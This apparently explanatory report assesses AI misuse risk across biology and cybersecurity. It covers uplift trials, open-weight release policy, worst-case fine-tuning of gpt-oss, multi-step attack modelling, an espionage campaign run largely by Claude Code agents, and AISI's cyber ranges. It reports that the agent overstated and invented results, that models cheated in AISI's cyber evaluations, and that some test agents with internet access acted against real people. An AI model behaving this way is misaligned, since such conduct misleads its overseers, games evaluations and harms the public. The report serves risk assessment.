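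Novices gain far more from models on tasks that need only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study involving SecureBio and Scale AI, found that models could let people with limited training perform at or above expert level. According to a review article, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), across eight sets of tasks in the study, novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

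That result supersedes the reassuring judgments of early 2024 about the information models can provide. If beginners can get good answers from a model at a desk, trouble with asking questions cannot fully explain the laboratory result, and much of the difficulty must lie in carrying out the answers with real equipment. The comparison is imperfect because participants at a desk were given the questions, while those in the laboratory had to work out what to ask.

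Beginners may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the replies. OpenAI's 2024 study found a larger gain among biologists than among students, though the biologists also used a less restricted model. People who already have some of the necessary skills need less help to become dangerous, but the Active Site trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

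The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials. They did the tasks separately, so even the nine who completed all three had not carried out a whole project, which matters when judging attacks with many steps. But they had only eight weeks, and the models they used are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

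### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide on protections before any of these results existed. In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter protections against biological misuse, and in July OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. The protections included filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security to prevent theft of the models. Neither company said it had proof that its model could help a novice make a weapon. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in Intelligibberish's *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (2026), said that testing before release "could not rule out the possibility" that the models could give such help.

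This reversed the burden of proof from 2024, when RAND and OpenAI looked for evidence of uplift and were reassured to find none that was significant. In 2025 the companies added safeguards because they could not find evidence that uplift was absent.

A rough calculation in Righetti (2025), *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, shows why that can be sensible. It estimates the danger from individuals or very small groups who might start an epidemic. It multiplies the number of people with the means by the shares who could make a virus, would escape detection and would try, then by the chance that an attack would spread. Righetti supposed that AI enabled another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning. The estimated annual probability of such an epidemic then rose from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, which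 adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. If a company thought there was a 1 in 10 chance that its model had this effect, the expected increase would still be about 1,200 deaths a year.

Graduates account for most of the increase because there are so many of them. Righetti put their number at about 20 million, compared with 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, so a small change in what graduates can do outweighs a large change among specialists. The inputs are mostly informed guesses, and the 90 percent range for the higher figure runs from 0.15 percent, which is also the central estimate without AI, to 13 percent.

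The Active Site trial came close to testing Anthropic's decision directly, because its participants could use Claude Opus 4 with the filters off. It found no sign that the model made beginners dangerous. But the main result is uncertain enough to allow for a success rate of about 17 percent with models, roughly 10 points above the rate without them. The trial, the largest so far, could not quite exclude an increase of the size that worried Righetti, though its tasks were simpler than making influenza. The companies' statement that they could not rule out meaningful help has therefore held up. It is unknown whether the safeguards prevented any harm, because there is no known attack that they might have stopped.

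Experts thought such measures could work. In the first survey, the median expert put the annual epidemic risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. With AI safeguards that users could not get around and a law requiring DNA sellers to check their customers and orders, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent. Both conditions are demanding. Filters on a hosted service cannot meet the first if people can download an equally capable model. As for the second, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert in a test of getting past DNA sellers' checks.

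It is also unclear how much uplift should trigger the strictest measures. Intelligibberish criticized Anthropic for setting its highest level of concern at a fivefold uplift without stating the starting point, since a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 percent and one from 20 to 100 percent are both fivefold. The Forecasting Research Institute's second panel gave a median estimate of 0.3 percent for the annual risk of a major outbreak, rising to 0.7 percent if a future trial found 25 percent success with models and 5 percent without. That fivefold uplift would only about double the estimated risk, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and luck.

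In 2025, OpenAI went further than "cannot rule out" and warned that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". It is still unclear whether that warning was right, because it was about the near future and the beginners in the trial used models from summer 2025. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 panel members who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. Parry and colleagues also asked what a repeat of the trial would find. The median forecast for the group with models was 7 percent in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. Those are small increases for a period in which the models have improved a great deal, and a trial of the same size probably could not detect either.

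## Open weights for language models

The filters that Anthropic and OpenAI added in 2025 to prevent biological misuse run on the companies' own computers, so they have no effect on a model that people can download. Once a developer publishes a language model's weights, anyone can modify the model, nobody can monitor all its uses, and the developer cannot take it back.

Modifying a model costs far less than building one. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's open Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 computer rental prices. A hospital can adapt a finished open model to its patient records without sending the records to another company. A criminal can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

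Some monitoring is still possible because some people rent open models from hosting companies such as Together, which know which models their customers use and could help a developer catch abuse. A website can delete a model's files, but anyone with a copy can still share it. According to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

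Developers don't fully control hosted models either, because users sometimes get past the safeguards. The added risk of open weights therefore depends partly on how many criminals those safeguards stop.

### Predictions after the LLaMA leak

In early 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who filled in a form and accepted a non-commercial license. The weights soon leaked. Two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with concerns about how the company had released the models. That year, other warnings addressed open models in general. Seger and colleagues expected them to help with malware, phishing and disinformation, and Gopal and colleagues warned about pandemic pathogens.

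Others expected open models to add little misuse risk. Some pointed out that the biological information models gave was already on the internet, or that information was not the main obstacle to making a weapon. Researchers had also shown that customers could weaken the safeguards of some hosted models. Kapoor and colleagues collected these arguments in February 2024 and concluded that the evidence of added risk was weak for several kinds of misuse, though not for sexual images.

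The two sides contradicted each other less than it seemed, because many of the warnings were about what more capable models might do, while the reassurances mostly described existing ones. In Kapoor and colleagues' account, neither side said when the harm would happen or how large it would be, so both sides' claims are hard to judge for accuracy.

### The Commerce Department decides to wait

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments and published the report in July 2024. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be warranted. It recommended active monitoring and no restrictions for the time being.

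NTIA judged the marginal risk of future open models by comparing them with open models already released, as well as with hosted models and other technology. The first of these baselines changes as more models are released. NTIA used it because a restriction cannot remove a model that people have already downloaded. It also warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one.

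The scope of NTIA's report excluded the clearest case of harm, which was the use of image generators to make fake sexual images. The executive order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA excluded those with fewer than 10 billion. The image generators used for the fakes were far smaller. NTIA acknowledged this and cited it as a reason to doubt that restricting large models would address some of the main risks.

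On weapons, NTIA wrote that no current model, open or hosted, offered uplift over information on the internet. That claim was stronger than the evidence supported, because OpenAI's study earlier that year had found a small gain for biologists using GPT-4, too uncertain to confirm or dismiss.

NTIA also considered that restrictions could push investment abroad and slow safety research that requires access to the weights, while developers in other countries kept releasing models. But tests of released models provide little information about the next one, so NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after the dangerous model was public.

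NTIA proposed watching hosted models to get earlier warning. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between when a new ability appears in a leading hosted model and when it appears in an open one. If the gap is eight months, the government has that long to decide whether to act.

For each risk, officials would choose indicators, set thresholds and prepare possible responses in advance. In NTIA's example, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials if a model enabled someone with a relevant master's degree to make a weapon from materials that a specialist supplier could sell without legal restrictions. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

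### How much of the monitoring happened

The government has measured how much time it has to respond, but it does not appear to have published the thresholds at which it would act. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report on January 20, 2025, according to legal notes on the website CustomsMobile. Policy then moved toward promoting open models. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan called for "leading open models founded on American values", as The Star's *China steals a march on US in tech title race* (2025) reported.

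Testing continued under the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, lagged behind leading US models. In April 2026, CAISI tested another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and put it about eight months behind the frontier, which is the kind of measurement NTIA had asked for.

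In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 while it was available only as a hosted model. They published their results on July 23, four days before the planned release of the weights. That was early enough for a government to act before release, but the US government had no obvious way to stop a Chinese company. NTIA had recognized that restrictions would depend heavily on international cooperation.

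The White House also has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cybersecurity risks of certain hosted models. The framework reportedly does not cover open-weight models so far (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

### OpenAI attacks its own model

In August 2025, almost six years after it released the full GPT-2, OpenAI published the weights of two language models called gpt-oss. Developers had usually estimated the danger of an open release by measuring how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests the model as released, while a determined attacker would modify it first.

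The OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning and at least $1 million to spend on computing. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one further. To simulate the attacker, the researchers made a version of the larger gpt-oss model that did not refuse requests, and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

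They compared the result with two baselines. One was OpenAI's o3, a hosted model the company had judged below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The other was a set of three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the rest. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model. The modified model was generally the most capable open model, but most of its leads were small, except for a clear lead on questions about laboratory procedures that had gone wrong.

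The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. The modified model scored below o3 on every test, and no model completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 percent of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of a program for flaws, but probably not when trying to stay hidden in someone else's network.

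OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the modified model did not reach the High threshold, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release added little risk.

This judgment is much more complete than most from 2023 because it specifies the attacker, the worst case and the baseline. The comparison with other open models was also stricter on gpt-oss than necessary, because the researchers did not give those models the same extra training. That training might have raised their scores and made gpt-oss's contribution look even smaller.

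The comparison with the High threshold is less certain. The researchers acknowledged that their training data was limited and their tools simple, so a real attacker might get more capability out of the model. The model may also have been only slightly below the threshold in biology. The modified version matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, and a month earlier OpenAI had started treating a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High.

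### What repeated small steps permit

Once gpt-oss was public, it became part of the baseline for judging the next developer's release. Wallace and colleagues recognized that this could lead to risk creep, in which many small increases in risk add up, and recommended considering absolute as well as marginal risk.

General ability has already risen in this way. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, and its scores for some leading open models show the pattern:

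| Open model | Released | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

Each model's range overlaps heavily with the next one's, so a developer who compared its model only with the previous one could fairly report little clear improvement. But the ranges for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.6 do not overlap. The total rise of 9.4 points is larger than the 8.2-point difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

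By January 2026, Kimi K2.5 had scored slightly above o3 on the index, less than six months after OpenAI had used o3 as a hosted model for comparison. This shows how quickly a comparison with the latest open models can become more permissive. The index measures general ability rather than danger, so the score does not show that any open model had reached OpenAI's High threshold.

### How far open models lag

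Open weights add less risk while hosted models are well ahead, because an attacker who wants the strongest model has to use a service that someone can monitor. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on October 16, 2026 that the best open model on its cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best hosted models from six to seven months earlier. In May of that year, Epoch AI had put the average gap in general ability at four months.

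In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a similar gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper. A long attempt to attack a simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

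How Kimi K3 compares with hosted models depends heavily on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a general text leaderboard. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it was far behind the best hosted models in July tests. On 41 known browser flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best hosted models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

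Public tests may overstate the abilities of open models in general. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that used 17 sets of tests, estimated that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to tests whose questions they can see, which may explain part of the difference.

However, an attacker does not always need the best model. In the simulated network attack, which had no active defenders, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best hosted models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Epoch AI reported on October 29 that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, whose browsers were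 therefore still vulnerable.

### Misuse that nobody can count

Most documented misuse of language models has involved hosted models, including malware that sent requests to Gemini and influence operations that used OpenAI's models. Few well-documented cases involve open models. NTIA mentioned one in which Llama 2 may have helped attackers download employees' login details.

It is plausible that criminals prefer hosted models and that open weights have therefore added little misuse risk. Hosted models are usually more capable and require no special hardware. Many harmful requests also look harmless, as those from the HONESTCUE malware did, so the people who send them have little reason to switch to an open model.

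The other reading is that criminals use open models and nobody notices. Google can find malicious requests in its own records, but Meta has no such records for a copy of Llama on someone's computer. If M is the true number of cases of misuse and d is the share that somebody detects, the ratio of hosted to open cases in published reports is:

(M_hosted × d_hosted) / (M_open × d_open)

Suppose criminals misuse hosted models 1,000 times and open models 3,000 times. If investigators detect 20 percent of the hosted cases and 1 percent of the open ones, they will report 200 hosted cases and 30 open ones. Hosted models will then account for 87 percent of reported misuse but only a quarter of actual misuse. The detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

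On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Smalley (2026) wrote in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the report focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. The chairs compared the models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment and warned that removing them later would take years and cost taxpayers billions.

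The chairs worried mainly about dependence on China and hidden risks to the companies using the models, not about criminals, so their report does little to confirm the warnings of 2023. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of the use of these models across the economy was "hard to track". If congressional investigators can't easily find out which models American businesses run, a shortage of reports of criminal use is weak evidence that criminals don't use them.

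Abusive images offer a partial check on developers' reports, because investigators can find them online without a developer's help. The images they found came mainly from an open model, Stable Diffusion, which supports the view that developers' reports understate the misuse of open models. The comparison with language models is imperfect, because hosted image generators usually block sexual pictures, which gives abusers a strong reason to choose open ones. A scammer who wants a polite email translated has no similar reason to avoid a hosted language model. Open language models probably account for more misuse than developers report, but not necessarily for most of it.

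Counts of misuse also leave out the benefits to defenders. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face, a website that distributes open models, had used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

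### Where the predictions stand

The fear that the LLaMA leak would lead to misuse causing large, visible harm was a false alarm. No major attack or disease outbreak has been publicly traced to LLaMA in more than three years. Whether LLaMA and its successors added to ordinary fraud and hacking is undecided, because the models' role in such crimes could easily have gone unnoticed. The warning about pandemic pathogens is also undecided, because it concerned what models might eventually make possible, and the 2025 laboratory trial was too small to rule out modest help to beginners.

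The expectation that open language models would add little risk beyond hosted ones appears to have been correct for the models of 2023 and 2024. Those open models were too weak to contribute much to the most serious attacks, and better hosted models were easy to use. It is too early to judge the prediction for the models of 2026. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of its hacking ability, which no developer can do with a model whose weights are public. UK AISI cautioned that the gap it measured does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in ability it saw in Mythos and GPT-5.5 in April. If they do, losing the safeguards will matter much more than it did with LLaMA.

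NTIA accurately described the research as of July 2024 when it concluded that there was not enough evidence to decide whether to restrict open weights. This conclusion did not show that open weights were safe, and NTIA did not claim that it did. NTIA's plan to act once risks crossed set thresholds remains largely untested, since the government does not seem to have publicly set any.

OpenAI's judgment that gpt-oss would add little risk has held up so far. gpt-oss scored below DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Thinking on Epoch AI's index of general ability, and stronger open models were released within months, so most attackers would have had little reason to choose it.

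## Why tests of single steps can miss the risk of whole attacks

A thief who wants a company's customer records has to get into its network, obtain a password that gives access to more of it, find the records and copy them out before anyone notices. Many tests of AI models score only one of these steps at a time. If a model's scores all rise modestly, it may have become much better at the whole attack or hardly better at all.

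### How small gains multiply

If an attack needs n steps, and success at one has no bearing on success at the others, its chance of success is the product of theirs:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose an attack has five steps and the attacker succeeds at each 30 percent of the time. The whole attack succeeds 0.24 percent of the time (0.3⁵), or about once in 400 tries. If a new model raises the success rate at each step to 50 percent, the whole attack succeeds 3.1 percent of the time (0.5⁵), or once in 32 tries. That is about a thirteenfold increase, even though the success rate at each step, which is what a single-step test measures, less than doubles.

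Suppose one step stays at 1 percent, perhaps because it requires getting past a careful bank clerk. Even if a model made the other four steps certain, the attack would succeed at most 1 percent of the time. If the model raised those four from 30 to 50 percent, the overall chance would rise from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 1,600. That increase matters little to someone who gets one try, but it could matter to a criminal who can make thousands of attempts for a few cents each, as in phishing.

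Phishing may itself have a bottleneck of this kind. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) cites an industry group's count of phishing attacks, which rose until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly. The group attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. If losing free addresses caused the drop, writing the emails was probably not what had limited attacks. The laboratory trial with novices fits this pattern, since models seemed to help with most of the separate steps but did not raise the share of people who finished all three tasks.

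*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that an ability may be below the level of concern alone but above it in combination with another. It also notes that when a single ability would open up a whole route to harm, safeguards can concentrate on that ability. The two cases therefore call for different precautions. The paper describes work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who defined a bottleneck as any step that takes at least 10 percent of an attack's total resources, and then estimated how much AI reduces the resources those steps need.

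People can overlook a multi-step attack even in a system they built. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described using AI models to look for mistakes in the setup of its own research platform. For less than £150, one model found a route of five independent steps that would let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

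### When one step affects the next

Multiplying the success rates of the steps assumes that the steps are independent, and in real attacks they often aren't. Suppose an attack has five steps, and half of all companies have careless security. An attacker succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time against the careless companies and 10 percent of the time against the rest. A tester who averaged over all the companies would record 50 percent for every step and predict that 3.1 percent of attacks succeed. The true figure is about 30 percent, because an attacker who succeeds at one step is probably facing a careless company and so will probably succeed at the next.

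A more general formula avoids the error by asking how likely each step is once the earlier ones have succeeded:

P = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

In this example, an attacker who gets through the first step has probably found a careless company, so the chance of getting through the second rises from 50 percent to 82 percent. Steps can also require the same skill. A method that moves an intruder from one computer to a second will often work again on a third.

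The steps can also depend on each other in ways that help the defender. A clumsy first step may set off an alarm that makes every later step harder. The thirteenfold gain is therefore only an illustration, since it assumes the steps are independent. If the five steps always succeeded or failed together, raising each step's chance of success from 30 to 50 percent would raise the whole attack's chance only from 30 to 50 percent.

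Attackers can also retry. If each step of a five-step attack has a 30 percent chance of success, three independent tries per step raise that chance to about 66 percent (1 − 0.7³). The whole attack then succeeds about 12 percent of the time, roughly 50 times as often as with one try per step, even though the model has not improved. This requires that failed tries go unnoticed.

### What attackers add after the test

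Retries are one example of a second kind of combination, in which attackers may give a model better instructions, better tools or a larger budget than it had in the developer's tests. They can connect it to hacking programs, let it keep notes between sessions, or have several copies divide the work. Lukošiūtė and Swanda observed that a test's scaffolding (the software around the model, also called a harness) is only one of the setups an attacker might use, and that attackers may build more effective ones.

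In an early measurement of the effect of repetition alone, Codex solved more than twice as many programming problems with 100 tries at each as with one. Repetition helps only if someone can recognize the correct answers. An agent attacking a network often can, because it can try a stolen password and see whether it opens the account.

In 2026, AISI reported that raising the cap on how much computing power an agent may use changed its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve, and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. A model tested under a low cap can therefore look safe only because it ran out of computing power.

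Based on its own tests, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton concludes in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk", and that tests should assess the model together with its harness, tools and freedom to act. The firm also urges the United States to speed up its AI offense and defense, but the point about testing doesn't depend on that advice.

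However, additions do not always help. When OpenAI gave its open model gpt-oss extra training for hacking, the model hardly improved. The US Department of Energy has a tool called Stormbreaker for measuring which additions matter. Testers can change one or more components, such as the prompt or the tools, and see how the results change. It helps to test components together, because a memory may add little until the model also has tools whose results are worth remembering.

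Risks that emerge after release matter most for open-weight models. If better scaffolding makes a model dangerous a year after release, its developer can tighten the controls on a hosted model but not on weights that people have already downloaded.

### An espionage campaign run largely by an agent

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected spies using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

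Human operators chose the targets. Copies of Claude then mapped each network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted through the data they found. The operators stepped in mainly to approve the next stage, such as using a stolen password to go deeper into the network or taking data out.

Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and using a way in, and the operator reviewed the work for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. If staff time limited the group, needing only a tenth to a fifth as much of it per operation would let the same staff run five to ten times as many operations.

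The group relied mostly on ordinary tools, such as open-source network scanners and password crackers, and used little custom malware. Its own development work went into connecting these tools to Claude and keeping track of progress over several days. A test of whether Claude could invent a new kind of malware would have missed what made it useful here. Checking requests one at a time had a similar weakness, because each task could look legitimate alone, and it was the sustained activity that eventually exposed the group.

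Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down. It often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside critics objected that nobody could verify the account. Security companies usually list technical traces in their intrusion reports, such as internet addresses and digital fingerprints of malicious files, so that other defenders can search their systems for them. Anthropic published none, although it said it had notified the affected organizations and shared information with authorities and industry partners. It also did not explain in detail how it arrived at the figure of 80 to 90 percent, or say whether the human share included building the software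 that ran the agents.

Even if every figure is right, the case does not show how much risk AI added. A well-funded state group could have attacked 30 organizations without AI, and Anthropic did not estimate how many break-ins the group would have managed that way. Anthropic suggested that less experienced groups might now be able to mount attacks on this scale, but the group it caught was professional, so the case is weak evidence for that.

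Other attackers have since assembled similar systems. In its May 2026 report on the AI-developed zero-day, Google Threat Intelligence Group also named two agent frameworks that a suspected Chinese group had used against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One, Hexstrike, ran with a memory system called Graphiti, which recorded what the agent had learned about the target so that it could choose its next tool. The other, Strix, used several agents to find possible flaws and check whether they were real. Google described the search for weaknesses but did not say that either target had lost data. It had also seen hackers test agents on deliberately vulnerable practice systems, apparently to make their attacks more reliable before using them.

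### Estimating the harm from whole attacks

One way to assess a whole attack is to estimate each part and combine the estimates. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each, they calculated:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

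They broke the chance of success into steps, using a standard catalog of 14 intruder goals, and asked for each step's probability given success at the one before. They first estimated losses without useful AI, then how the numbers would change if attackers had unrestricted use of the best models of late 2025, judged by two sets of hacking tests.

Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most for amateur phishing. No single factor of the four accounted for most of the increase in every scenario. In the estimates, attacks on large infrastructure had a bottleneck like the one in the second example, because current models could not help much with sophisticated exploits. A model that passed all the tests was expected to remove that bottleneck.

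Murray and colleagues estimated that AI would lower expected losses from state espionage, the activity Anthropic had reported a month earlier. One reason they gave was that unreliable tools would hinder skilled spies. This lowered several factors only slightly, but multiplying them together produced a large overall drop. Claude's false reports are the kind of problem the estimate assumed, but the group in Anthropic's report still found the agent useful enough to run it against about 30 targets. The second reason was that the estimates with AI often had narrower ranges than those without it, which cut off the rare, very large losses and lowered the average.

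For eight of the nine scenarios, the estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers had answer as five imaginary experts. Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 approached, estimated the remaining scenario, ransomware against small companies. The model also estimated that scenario. Its probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower.

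Errors in the formula's three quantities multiply, just as gains do. If all three were 70 percent too low, the expected loss would be less than 3 percent of its proper value (0.3³). In places, the human experts predicted an increase more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. Murray and colleagues advised against using their exact figures for decisions.

Their models also leave out defenders' responses and any safeguards that might keep attackers from using the AI. In these models, each step either succeeds or fails, so a break-in that works but leaves traces counts the same as a clean one. Neither set of tests measures the ability to deceive people, though phishing was the scenario with the largest increase. And the method can't cover a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

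### Rehearsing whole attacks

Evaluators can instead let a model attempt an entire attack on a simulated network, known as a cyber range. AISI built one called The Last Ones, which imitates a small company with weak defenses. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

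Scores on single tasks gave only a rough idea of how well models could carry out whole attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.4 passed 52.4 percent of AISI's expert-level tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent. GPT-5.4 had never finished The Last Ones, while GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, a difference of two could easily be luck, but it is in the direction the product model predicts.

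Small differences in reliability also matter more over a long chain. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3 percent chance of success at each step to finish 3 attempts in 10, and a 98.4 percent chance to finish 6 in 10. A test of one step would need hundreds of trials to tell those rates apart. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before.

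| Range | Model | Whole attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Those first two ranges had no active defenders, and the model started with access to the network. AISI then built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes the hardest so far, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, tested with their safeguards against hacking switched off, found their own routes. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the newer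 model succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours, longer than the five in that title, and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

The testers themselves had misjudged the pace. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer". AISI had built Zero Energy only after April. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by urging organizations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack.

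Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-defended company in some ways. It had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI responding to alarms. AISI had turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. An error in the router's setup also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so they could skip a step of the attack. If a model would have managed that step only half the time, its success rate on the full attack would be half the measured rate.

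Other omissions could make the models look weaker than they would be in use. Zorz noted that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guide might all improve the results. AISI tested the models alone and did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. The network was also small and entirely on-premises, whereas most organizations depend on cloud services, which have different weaknesses.

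A completed attack is not always reliable evidence of skill, either. In July, AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so examiners have to check how a model completed an attack as well as whether it did.

Making the tests more realistic can endanger people outside them. AISI gave agents internet access in some tests because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real people. AISI disclosed this in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on October 1 that most testing could resume, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring. Those limits protect the public but also remove some tools that a real attacker would give the model.

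## Attack routes that the assessments did not list

Testers can try only the attacks they think of, and written assessments have the same limit. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged this. They took their seven kinds of misuse from earlier writing about open models, so their survey would also miss any misuse that those writers had overlooked. Two older exercises tried to list the misuses of AI more generally, and enough time has passed to compare both lists with what happened.

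### Nineteen threats from an Oxford workshop

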